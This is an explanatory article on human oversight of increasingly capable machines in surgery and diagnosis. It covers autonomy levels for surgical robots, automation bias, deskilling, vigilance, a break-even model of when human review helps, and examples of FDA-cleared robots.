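# Human oversight of increasingly capable machines in surgery and other skilled work

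## What it means for a person to oversee a machine in skilled work

In human oversight, a trained person, the overseer, watches what a machine does and corrects it, stops it or takes over when it goes wrong. Hospitals and airlines rely on it wherever a machine does part of a job that skilled practitioners once did entirely themselves, such as moving instruments inside a patient, looking for bleeding on a brain scan or holding an aircraft on course. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate: someone has to assign the duty, train the person who holds it and fit it into the organisation's routines. A clinician who happens to be in the room while a machine is running is not overseeing it.

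How much work remains for the person varies a great deal, even within one operation. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must find the duct and the artery that lead to the organ, clip and cut them, and free the gallbladder from the liver. Suppose first that she does all this by teleoperation, controlling a robot from a console a few metres from the patient. The robot's instruments move only as she moves the controls. The robot may filter out her hand tremor or scale down her movements, but it starts nothing by itself.

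Suppose next that she hands over one step, placing a clip on the duct. She indicates where the clip should go, the robot places it, and she watches with a stop control within reach. This is supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over.

In the third version, the robot performs a whole phase of the operation, the clipping and cutting. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that a robot did this on eight gallbladders outside the body and succeeded on all eight without human intervention. The phase consists of 17 tasks, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. One part of the software chose each task and put it into words, and another part turned those words into movements. A person could still give the robot spoken instructions, such as to move its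 left arm a bit to the left, as Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes. Unlike a surgeon watching a single clip being placed, one supervising this robot must keep track of which task it has reached and notice, before it cuts, if it has mistaken one tube for another.

### Who decides and who acts

Engineers grade these arrangements by autonomy level, a number from 0 to 5 for how much a surgical robot decides and does by itself. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed the scale in *Medical robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial that drew on the levels already used for self-driving cars.

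| Level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon | The surgeon; the robot follows her commands |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon | The surgeon, in continuous control, while the robot guides or restrains her movements |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon chooses the task and, for example, where a row of stitches should run | The robot, for that task; the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed |
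| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies; the surgeon selects or approves one | The robot, without close oversight |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot, under the supervision of a qualified doctor | The robot |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot | The robot; the operation needs no human |

The overseer's role changes most between Levels 1 and 2. Up to Level 1 her control is continuous, so the instruments stop when her hands do. From Level 2 upwards her control is discrete, which means she starts the machine, approves what it proposes, or halts it. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues depict this as a switch that passes control from surgeon to robot for the duration of a task. They write that even at Level 4 a surgeon always supervises and can take back control at any time. Yang and colleagues compared a Level 4 robot to a resident who operates under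 an attending surgeon, and they regarded Level 5 as science fiction.

The teleoperated gallbladder removal belongs at Level 0 and the single clip at Level 2. The whole phase is harder to classify. The robot decided on its own when to move on and how to correct a slip, which goes beyond Level 2, but it did not decide whether a patient needed the operation or how the rest of it should go. Kim and colleagues claim only "step-level autonomy".

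Experts sometimes assign the same machine different levels of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot, so they place teleoperation at Level 1, along with 42 of the 49 robots they reviewed. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, places most commercial systems at Level 0. Much of this difference comes from how the levels are defined. Lee and colleagues place a robot that mills bone according to a surgeon-approved plan at Level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place it at Level 4. Gumbs and colleagues add that the cardiac pacemaker works at Level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

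Lee and colleagues also ask, at each level, who generates the possible actions, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. The answers are often more informative than the level number. They caution that the level is not a complete measure of risk, because risk depends on the procedure. An autonomy level also describes only how the surgeon and the robot divide the work, so it doesn't indicate whether the person watching would catch a mistake.

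### Four forms of oversight

When the overseer acts determines which errors she can still prevent.

Under direct control, every movement begins with the surgeon's hand. The robot makes no decisions, so she has to watch it only for mechanical or software failure. Her own mistakes still reach the patient through the instruments.

The surgeon approves the plan before anything irreversible happens, so she has time to study it and correct a badly drawn outline or the wrong size of implant. Her approval cannot guard against events the plan leaves out, such as tissue that shifts under the instrument. Lee and colleagues and Attanasio and colleagues both expect a Level 3 robot to update its plan during execution, so it may carry out a later version than the one she approved.

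Live supervision with the power to stop the machine fills part of this gap. Its weakness is takeover time, the time between a machine's failure and the overseer's effective control of the task. If the machine can sever a duct in one second and the surgeon needs two to see that the cut is in the wrong place, even a stop control that works perfectly will not prevent the injury.

In diagnosis, oversight usually means reviewing decisions afterwards. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that highlights suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. A radiologist or emergency clinician looks at the highlighted regions and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist later audits those diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the software's accuracy. Gaube and colleagues call correcting a single output real-time oversight and looking for patterns across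 many cases systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer to enforce regulations and contracts. An audit can help the patient whose scan it covers if the error is still reversible, since a radiologist can reread a scan within the hour. After a duct has been severed, a review benefits only later patients.

A single procedure can combine several of these kinds of oversight. For example, the surgeon who uses the bone-milling robot approves a plan and then watches the cutting tool. Readers who are told only that "a human was in the loop" therefore cannot know what that human could have prevented.

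### Dependence, loss of control and loss of an effective check

Discussions of clinicians and machines tend to treat as one three problems that can occur separately. The following cases are invented, but none requires unusual technology.

A radiologist reads head scans with software that marks suspected bleeds. She dismisses its false marks and can overrule it whenever she likes, so the final reports contain fewer errors than the software's output. After some years, however, she no longer searches the whole image systematically. When the software is down for a day, she misses small bleeds that she would once have found. This is dependence, which means the work can no longer be done, or done as well, without the machine.

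An eye surgeon checks the settings of a laser before it cuts a flap in the cornea, and she has caught wrongly entered depths this way. Her check removes errors, but she has lost control of the cut itself, because the laser finishes before she could react. She has kept up the older technique with a blade, so she could stop using the laser tomorrow.

A cardiologist signs off electrocardiograms that a computer has already interpreted. He can change any interpretation with a few keystrokes, and he reads a tracing without the computer's interpretation as well as he ever did. But the queue is long and the computer is usually right, so he signs what it has written, and its errors go uncorrected. He still has the skill to find those errors and the control to fix them, but he is no longer an effective check on the computer.

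These problems therefore need different remedies. A faster stop control would not help the cardiologist. Practice without the machine might restore the radiologist's ability to search images, but it would not help the eye surgeon interrupt the laser.

### What an effective check requires

Oversight is an effective check when it leaves fewer or less serious errors than the machine would make alone. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. In handover, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes only on bad outputs, well enough that the pair outperforms either partner alone. An effective check requires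 less than full synergy, because the pair has to outperform only the machine. Oversight can fail to meet even this standard because of wrongful overrides, in which the overseer rejects a correct output and adds an error that the machine alone would not have made. A more accurate machine produces more correct outputs that the overseer could reject.

Five conditions have to hold for the check to work. First, the overseer has to see the relevant information. A surgeon watching a camera image cannot see bleeding behind the organ, and she may not be able to see where the robot has calculated the duct to be. The overseer also has to pay attention, so oversight may fail even when the display is complete. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal mind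 cannot help wandering.

She must also be able to recognize both correct and incorrect outputs. This takes expertise in the task itself, so deskilling, the loss of a skill after a machine takes over its exercise, is a concern for oversight as well as for manual work. Yang and colleagues warned in 2017 that dexterity and basic surgical skills may decline as robots take over more of the operation. Someone who reads the machine's answer first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so some researchers propose withholding the answer until the person has formed a view.

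The third condition is time. A few seconds between a warning and the harm may not be enough for the overseer to understand what is happening. Sterz and colleagues point out that in extreme cases the overseer also loses the power to act, because nobody can press an override that is available for only a split second.

An overseer also needs the power to intervene. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button is broken, cannot prevent harm. In surgery, stopping is not always safe. If the robot halts with an artery half divided, the surgeon must be able to finish the job by hand, so her power to intervene depends partly on manual skill, which deskilling erodes. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control when an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

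Finally, the overseer needs a reason to use that power. Accountability may make people more attentive, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Another obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to pay attention to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. So improving the machine can weaken human oversight of it, even if the person's training and authority stay the same. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that motivating and satisfying work can help by making the right intentions more likely.

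These five conditions are a finer division of four proposed by Sterz and colleagues. Their "epistemic access" covers both seeing the information and judging it, "causal power" is the power to intervene, and "fitting intentions" corresponds to having a reason to act. The fourth, "self-control", includes the ability to keep one's attention on the task, without which a person will not read even the best display. They do not list time separately, since a lack of it reduces both knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking.

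No single method of studying these conditions covers all five. A mathematical model can show how accurate an overseer must be, relative to the machine, for her interventions to help, but not how accurate surgeons actually are. Robot demonstrations show what a machine can do on particular tissue, but they do not test the overseer if nobody has to step in. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice can directly measure whether they tell right from wrong, though usually in calmer or more artificial conditions than a hospital shift. Comparisons of the machine alone, the clinician alone and the two together come closest to measuring an effective check, because they include the machine's own error rate. Field studies that follow practitioners after a machine arrives are better for studying dependence and deskilling, but much else in a hospital changes over the same months. Accident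 investigations can establish which condition failed in a given case, and often the second at which it failed, but they cannot give a failure rate, because errors that an overseer catches in time are seldom recorded. Laws show whom society expects to intervene, and surveys show what professionals believe about their own vigilance, but both are weak evidence that intervention works. Tests of remedies deliberately change one condition, for instance by training people on machine errors or delaying the machine's answer, so they give the most direct indication of which condition was limiting the overseer.

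## Theory: when a human check improves on a capable machine

Whether an overseer removes more errors than her wrongful overrides add depends partly on how accurate the machine is.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the machine's error rate. The overseer catches a share s of its errors, and she puts right a share c of those she catches. She therefore removes errors in e × s × c of all cases. In the other 1 − e of cases the machine is correct. She wrongly overrides a share f of these correct outputs, and a share d of her wrongful overrides do harm, so she adds errors in (1 − e) × f × d of all cases. Oversight reduces errors only if

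e × s × c > (1 − e) × f × d

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, c and d both equal 1, because rejecting an answer such as "no bleed" either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one. In surgery, both can be lower. A surgeon may see that the robot has cut the wrong duct but be unable to repair it fully, which lowers c. She may also halt the robot for no good reason and lose only half a minute, which lowers d.

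Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs, and c and d both equal 1. The condition becomes e/(1 − e) > 0.05/0.8, so the check improves on the machine alone only if the machine's error rate, e, is above about 5.9%.

| Machine's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the overseer misses | Errors her overrides add | Total with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
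| 200 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 59 | 12 | 47 | 59 |
| 20 | 4 | 49 | 53 |

She removes more than half the errors with the worst of these machines but more than doubles them with the best, although her judgement is equally good with both. When c and d equal 1, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. At a 20% error rate she overrides 200 outputs and is right about 160 of them, whereas at 2% she overrides 65 and is right about 16.

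If she can correct only half of the errors she catches, the break-even point rises to about 11%. This is why the same person can be a useful check on a scan, where she can change the report, but a poor one on a moving instrument.

Counting errors also gives a severed duct the same weight as a needless pause. Suppose a caught error is 20 times as grave as a wrongful override. The break-even error rate then falls to about 0.3%. At a 2% error rate, the machine alone does 400 units of harm per 1,000 cases (20 errors at 20 units each). With the overseer, the total is 129 units, 80 from the 4 errors she misses and 49 from her 49 wrongful overrides. She more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by about two-thirds. Two hospital managers could therefore agree on every measured rate and still disagree about whether to keep her. The weighting can also favour the machine, since taking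 over from a robot by hand mid-task may be more dangerous than the error the surgeon thought she saw.

A hospital with a very good machine will find it hard to learn whether its human check is above or below break-even, because estimating s requires observing how the overseer handles real errors, which are rare. Observing about 50 errors takes 2,500 cases at a 2% error rate and nearly 17,000 at 0.3%.

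### The argument that capability removes the check

In the arithmetic so far, only the machine improves. A stronger argument holds that its improvement also makes the overseer worse. It has five premises:

1. As the machine improves, its errors become rarer, so e falls.
2. The errors that remain are ones that people also miss, which lowers s.
3. Rare errors dull the overseer's attention, which lowers s further.
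4. She does less of the work herself and loses skill, so she recognises fewer errors and repairs them less well.
5. The machine acts faster than she can respond, which pushes c towards zero.

If all five hold, then beyond some level of machine capability the human check no longer removes more errors than it adds. Only the fall in e depends on capability alone. The others depend on people, tasks and design, and any of them could hold for one operation but not another.

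Much of this argument goes back to the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable try to eliminate him, but still leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring the automatic system, which the company installed because it does the job better than he does. He cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it works faster and takes more into account than he can. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, Bainbridge asked, how is he to decide which decisions to accept? She called this monitoring an "impossible task". Sterz and colleagues note the same difficulty with current AI, much of which developers build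 to outdo human experts in some respect.

Her objection is strong when the person and the machine use the same information to make the same judgement, but weaker when the person knows something the machine does not.

### Rarer errors, and errors that people share

Total errors can rise even as the error rate per case falls, if the number of cases grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because developers use AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The break-even condition still applies to each case, but the overseer has three times as many cases to review.

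People would plausibly miss some of the errors that a capable machine still makes. A blurred scan is difficult for both the radiologist and the software, and software that learned from radiologists' past readings may have learned to miss the same things. But a person may also have evidence that the machine lacks. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Similarly, a surgeon might remember that an earlier operation moved the patient's anatomy, when no record available to the robot mentions it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related point that designers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt them.

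Separate evidence can add a lot of value. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

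Independence is a strong assumption, however. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI system that misses 30% will together miss only 6%. This figure is the product of the two rates, which is valid only if the AI system is no more likely to miss a hazard when the person has missed it. If the AI system misses everything that the person misses, the pair still misses 20%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so it covers only half of the break-even condition.

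Evidence from general question-answering suggests that some overlap is real. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Under one form of assistance, 61% of participants adopted the model's suggestion when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, so they usually caught the error but failed to put it right. Because the researchers chose items on which the model was unsure, the figures provide little evidence about errors that it makes confidently, where a broken leg would be most useful to know about.

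People may also look for errors in the wrong places. According to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), what makes a task hard for a person does not necessarily make it hard for an AI system. An overseer who checks less carefully when a case seems easy to her may therefore miss the machine's errors. If people and machines fail on different cases, she could catch more of the machine's errors, but she has less idea where to look for them.

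### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to sustain attention while waiting for an infrequent event, since military surveillance in the Second World War made it a practical problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review chapter, connects this research to automation, which turned the operator from an active controller into a supervisor. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's 1950 experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She doubted that the classic remedy, making the operator keep a log, would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

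Fatigue only partly explains missed errors. In signal detection theory, how many errors an observer catches depends on her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell a bad output from a good one, and her threshold, which is how much evidence she requires before she acts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance often miss shifts in this threshold because they measure only accuracy and agreement with the machine.

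When machine errors are rare, an overseer should raise her threshold for overriding the machine, because most outputs that look suspicious are correct. The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence for good and bad outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs can minimise her total errors, counting both missed errors and wrong overrides, by adjusting her threshold. She should catch about 75% of the machine's errors if it is wrong 20% of the time, but only about 37% if it is wrong 2% of the time, though she is fully alert in both cases. An overseer who misses a larger share of errors as the machine improves may therefore be minimising total errors, even though the hospital employs her to catch the machine's errors.

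Attention also takes effort, and she has less reason to make that effort when the machine seldom fails. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people put in less effort when the machine they work with is more accurate. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon found that the pay an employer must offer to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

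As a simplified example, suppose a hospital pays the overseer a bonus for every correct final result, and checking a case takes effort she values at one dollar. If the machine errs 20% of the time, 80% of results are correct when she never checks, and 96% are correct when she checks every case and catches four errors in five. The bonus must be at least $6.25 per correct result to make checking worth her effort. If the machine errs 2% of the time, the figures are 98% and 99.6%, and the bonus must be at least $62.50. The hospital would have to pay it on nearly every case and could barely tell from the results whether she was checking. Surgeons do not work for such bonuses, and many care what happens to the patient, so the model probably overstates how fast their effort would fall as the machine improves. Their time is still limited, though, and *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors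 can review only so many cases.

Bainbridge's answer to the vigilance problem was to have an automatic alarm monitor the machine. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, call a person who works with such an alarm an alerted monitor. They used signal detection theory to analyse the person and the alarm as a single system, because each affects the other's performance. False alarms matter more as the machine improves. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of the machine's errors and for 5% of its correct outputs. Per 1,000 cases, a machine that errs 20% of the time gives 180 true alarms and 40 false ones. At a 2% error rate there are 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so an overseer who doubts an alarm is usually right. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working.

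The premise about attention applies more strongly to a person who sits and watches than to a radiologist who must reach her own conclusion on every scan, because the radiologist always has something to do. Bainbridge similarly wrote that manual operators notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use for control, but may miss changes on the others.

### Skill and speed

Bainbridge's account of skill loss starts from how plant operators change a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves there smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced. He will then be slower to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from his own clumsy correction. He also has to take over when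 something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. The overseer also needs a current picture of the work. Bainbridge noted that some manual operators came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A surgeon who takes over from a robot in the middle of a dissection does not have that long to prepare.

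Bainbridge was already concerned in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in surgery, where the surgeons now supervising robots learned to operate by hand. In theory, regular practice can prevent the loss of skill, and Bainbridge proposed a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulators where that was impractical. But she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. A hospital that buys a robot to save surgeons' time is unlikely to have planned for that much training.

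The instrument's speed matters because the overseer needs time to take over. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels 20 mm during a two-second takeover, far enough to pass through a vessel a few millimetres wide. At 1 mm a second, it travels 2 mm. Her reaction time is the same in both cases, so whether she can prevent the injury depends on the speed the manufacturer chose.

Bainbridge classified failures by how much time they leave the operator to respond. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual shutdown is acceptable. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised enough to perform without thinking. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, the response must be automated. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. She also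 warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Even a quick operator then takes over late.

A machine's speed is therefore a much bigger problem for live supervision than for approving a plan or reviewing a scan. Even in live supervision, a designer can slow the machine down or make it pause before an irreversible step. Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a pace and by methods the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient.

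### Whether checking is easier than doing

One reply to the whole argument is that a person can check a machine's work without being as good as the machine. A surgeon can test a join in the bowel for leaks even if she could not have sewn it so neatly. Where such a test exists, s can stay high even when the machine far surpasses her, and losing manual skill does little to weaken her ability to find errors, though she would still need that skill to repair the leak.

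Many outputs have no such test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, distinguishes software that scores a well-defined task from general-purpose AI that produces a piece of analysis. An officer can ask whether a score makes sense given what else he knows. To find an error in an analysis, the paper argues, he must already know the correct analysis or work it out himself, in which case the machine has saved him no work. The paper calls human review of such work incoherent, which is too strong as a general claim, because a reviewer can spot a false date or a misquoted witness without redoing the whole analysis. The claim is closer to the truth for omissions, which are hard to notice without knowing what the analysis should contain.

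Diagnosis involves both kinds of check. When software marks bleeds on a scan, the radiologist can catch a false mark by looking only at the marked spot, but to catch a missed bleed she has to search the whole scan, which is the job the software was supposed to shorten. An overseer may therefore have a high s for false marks and a low s for missed bleeds on the same machine.

Better displays can make checking quicker without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident when the interface stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

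### Whether wrongful overrides fall as trust grows

In the worked numbers, f stays at 5% whatever the machine's error rate, which is their most questionable assumption. An overseer who has watched a machine succeed thousands of times should become less willing to overrule it, so f should fall.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this would help. If our overseer had the same sensitivity as before but used the best threshold for each machine, she would leave 78 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 80 when the machine makes 200, and about 15 instead of 53 when it makes 20. So she need never make things worse, provided that she adjusts her threshold. But she would remove only about 5 of the better machine's errors, compared with 122 of the weaker machine's, and a hospital might reasonably ask whether that is worth her salary.

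Amin and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which the person and the machine each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The precision of an estimate is the inverse of its variance, so higher precision means a better estimate. Let p be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h that of the person's own evidence and a that of the machine's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person sees the machine's estimate and makes the final decision.

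A person who used both sources perfectly would always do at least as well as the machine. Amin and colleagues assume instead that she treats its estimate as independent of her own and so counts the shared clues twice, an error known as correlation neglect. Her expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The machine's error when it decides alone is 1/(p + a). In this example, p and h are 1 and the overlap is 0.45. If the machine's evidence is as precise as the person's (a = 1), her error with its help is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for either alone. If the machine's evidence is twice as precise as hers (a = 2), her error is 0.36 and the machine's alone is 0.33, so she makes the decision worse by taking part. With perfect reasoning her error would be 0.331, about half a percent lower than the machine's, because at that precision the machine already has 90% of her clues.

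The crossover comes when the machine is about 1.5 times as precise as the surgeon. With an overlap of 0.67 it comes at 1.1 times, and above 0.75 the machine alone is better as soon as it surpasses her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better if machines improve and people's use of them does not. This assumes that the machine has access to enough of the relevant clues. In their set-up, the machine cannot access some clues, such as certain physical observations made in real time, and if these are important enough the crossover may never come. A new sensor could give the machine access to them, and the surgeon who knows about the broken leg would then lose her advantage.

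People do not always adjust as they should. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* cites Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured something close to f in an online experiment. Laypeople judged whether statements were true or false after seeing an AI model's estimate of the probability. When the model was confident, they were right less often than they would have been by following it.

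The economists used these responses to predict how accurate decisions would be with a better model. In the experiment, GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, was right about 73.3% of the time alone. They predicted that accuracy would rise by 0.8 percentage points, to 74.1%, if people made every decision with its help. In an August 2026 revision, they repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right 86.4% of the time alone. Assuming people behaved the same way, they predicted that having people make every decision with its help would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, to 83.0%.

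This is the clearest illustration so far of a machine crossing the break-even point, but nobody ran the experiment with the newer model. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a stated probability from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o, and growing trust might change their response. There is some reason to think trust alone would not prevent the loss in accuracy, since people who trust a machine may still overrule it if they are more confident in their own judgment. When Agarwal and colleagues separated the causes, most of the loss came from participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the model would have raised it by 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study involving Agarwal found the opposite pattern among radiologists, who gave too little weight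 to the AI and were not overconfident.

If an overseer can't adjust well, the hospital can choose which cases she sees. Suppose the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases as uncertain, which on average contain 15.5 of the errors. The overseer who turned 20 errors into 53 by reviewing everything now reviews only those 100. She misses about 3 of the 15.5 errors and adds about 4 new ones. The other 900 cases contain 4.5 errors, so the total is roughly 12. Agarwal and colleagues found that this type of policy was the best available in their setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy would send people only 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve on the model alone by only 0.4 points.

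Selective review depends on whether the overseer can correct the errors she catches in the hard cases. If she corrects only 29% of them, about the rate in the question-answering study, the total in the example returns to 21. Her time also costs money. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) simulated policies that assign work to a machine, a person or both. In complex tasks, using both could give the best economic result, but if the person and machine did not strengthen each other, using both could do worse than either alone because it carried the cost of both.

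### Consent and accountability

Even if an overseer no longer reduces errors, a hospital may have other reasons to keep her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes two roles for the person in the loop. It traces the first, preventing unintended harm, to aviation and the second, authorising consequential actions, to the debate over autonomous weapons. The break-even condition concerns only the first role. A patient may agree to an operation on the understanding that a particular surgeon will decide what happens to her body and answer for it afterwards, and a lower error rate does not replace that understanding. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

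Accountability can go wrong when the accountable person has no real influence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a larger system fails, whether or not she could have prevented the failure. A surgeon who must answer for a robot that moves too fast for her to stop would be in that position. She could still explain the risks to the patient beforehand, decide with him whether to use the robot, and account for the result, since none of these requires her to react within two seconds.

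## Demonstrations: what surgical robots do without the surgeon's hand

Nearly all robotic surgery today is teleoperation. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with the teleoperated da Vinci robot in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). In September 2026, surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals (Nordqvist, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, 2026). A much smaller group of machines cuts tissue while the surgeon watches, and some have done so for decades.

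### The robots that hospitals can buy

Lee and colleagues counted the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They downloaded all records since January 2015 from two FDA databases and searched a third for robots. One researcher then screened 37,981 records by hand. The search ended in December 2023 and found 49 robots. The FDA had first cleared 15 of these before 2015 and later cleared them again for added capabilities.

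| Autonomy level, as Lee and colleagues define it | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance (includes teleoperation) | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, and it had cleared no others by the end of the search eight years later. The market grew quickly in those years, but 30 of the 34 robots that were new since 2015 were at Level 1, where a surgeon controls the machine continuously.

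Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with tasks such as steering the camera and measuring distances. Most of the autonomy Lee and colleagues found was of an older kind, in which the robot follows a programmed sequence and uses its sensors to stay on course. A surgeon can inspect that sequence before it starts, but the experimental robots described below that learned from examples have no such sequence to inspect, because they work out each movement as they go.

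The count is almost three years old, but reviewers still rely on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats its percentages, but also says the Level 3 robots can suture, which is wrong because none of the three does.

### Four machines that cut under supervision

ROBODOC was an early robot that hollowed out the thigh bone to make room for an artificial hip. According to the review *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, it did this more effectively than human hands. Its successor, the TSolution One, also prepares knees. Planning software designs the cut for the individual patient, and the surgeon approves it. She then registers the anatomy, showing the robot where the bone lies so that it can line up the plan with the patient. After that, the robot mills the bone while she watches a monitor and the cutting tool, ready to stop the robot.

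At that stage she can see that the cutter is about to hit a muscle, but she can hardly judge by eye whether the cavity is a millimetre too wide. She has to catch errors of that size earlier, when she approves the plan and checks the registration. If the registration is wrong, the robot will cut in the wrong place even if the plan is good.

Stryker's Mako system, also for hips and knees, leaves the saw in the surgeon's hand. A robotic arm holds the saw with her and resists when she pushes it past the edge of the planned cut. She supplies every movement and the cutting stops when she lets go, so takeover time is not a problem. Here the machine checks the surgeon, preventing slips that a human assistant would notice too late. She still has to check that the boundary is in the right place, because it depends on the same kind of registration as the milling robot's plan. A surgeon who has learned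 to rely on the boundary may be slower to notice when it is wrong.

In Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon views the gland through a scope and on ultrasound and marks the tissue to remove. The AquaBeam robot then removes it with a jet of water. Lee and colleagues place this robot at Level 2. Because the surgeon plans from images taken during the operation, the anatomy has less time to change than it would after a scan taken weeks before. The surgeon follows the jet on ultrasound and can stop it. The jet uses no heat, so it doesn't seal the blood vessels it opens, and the surgeon still has to control the bleeding.

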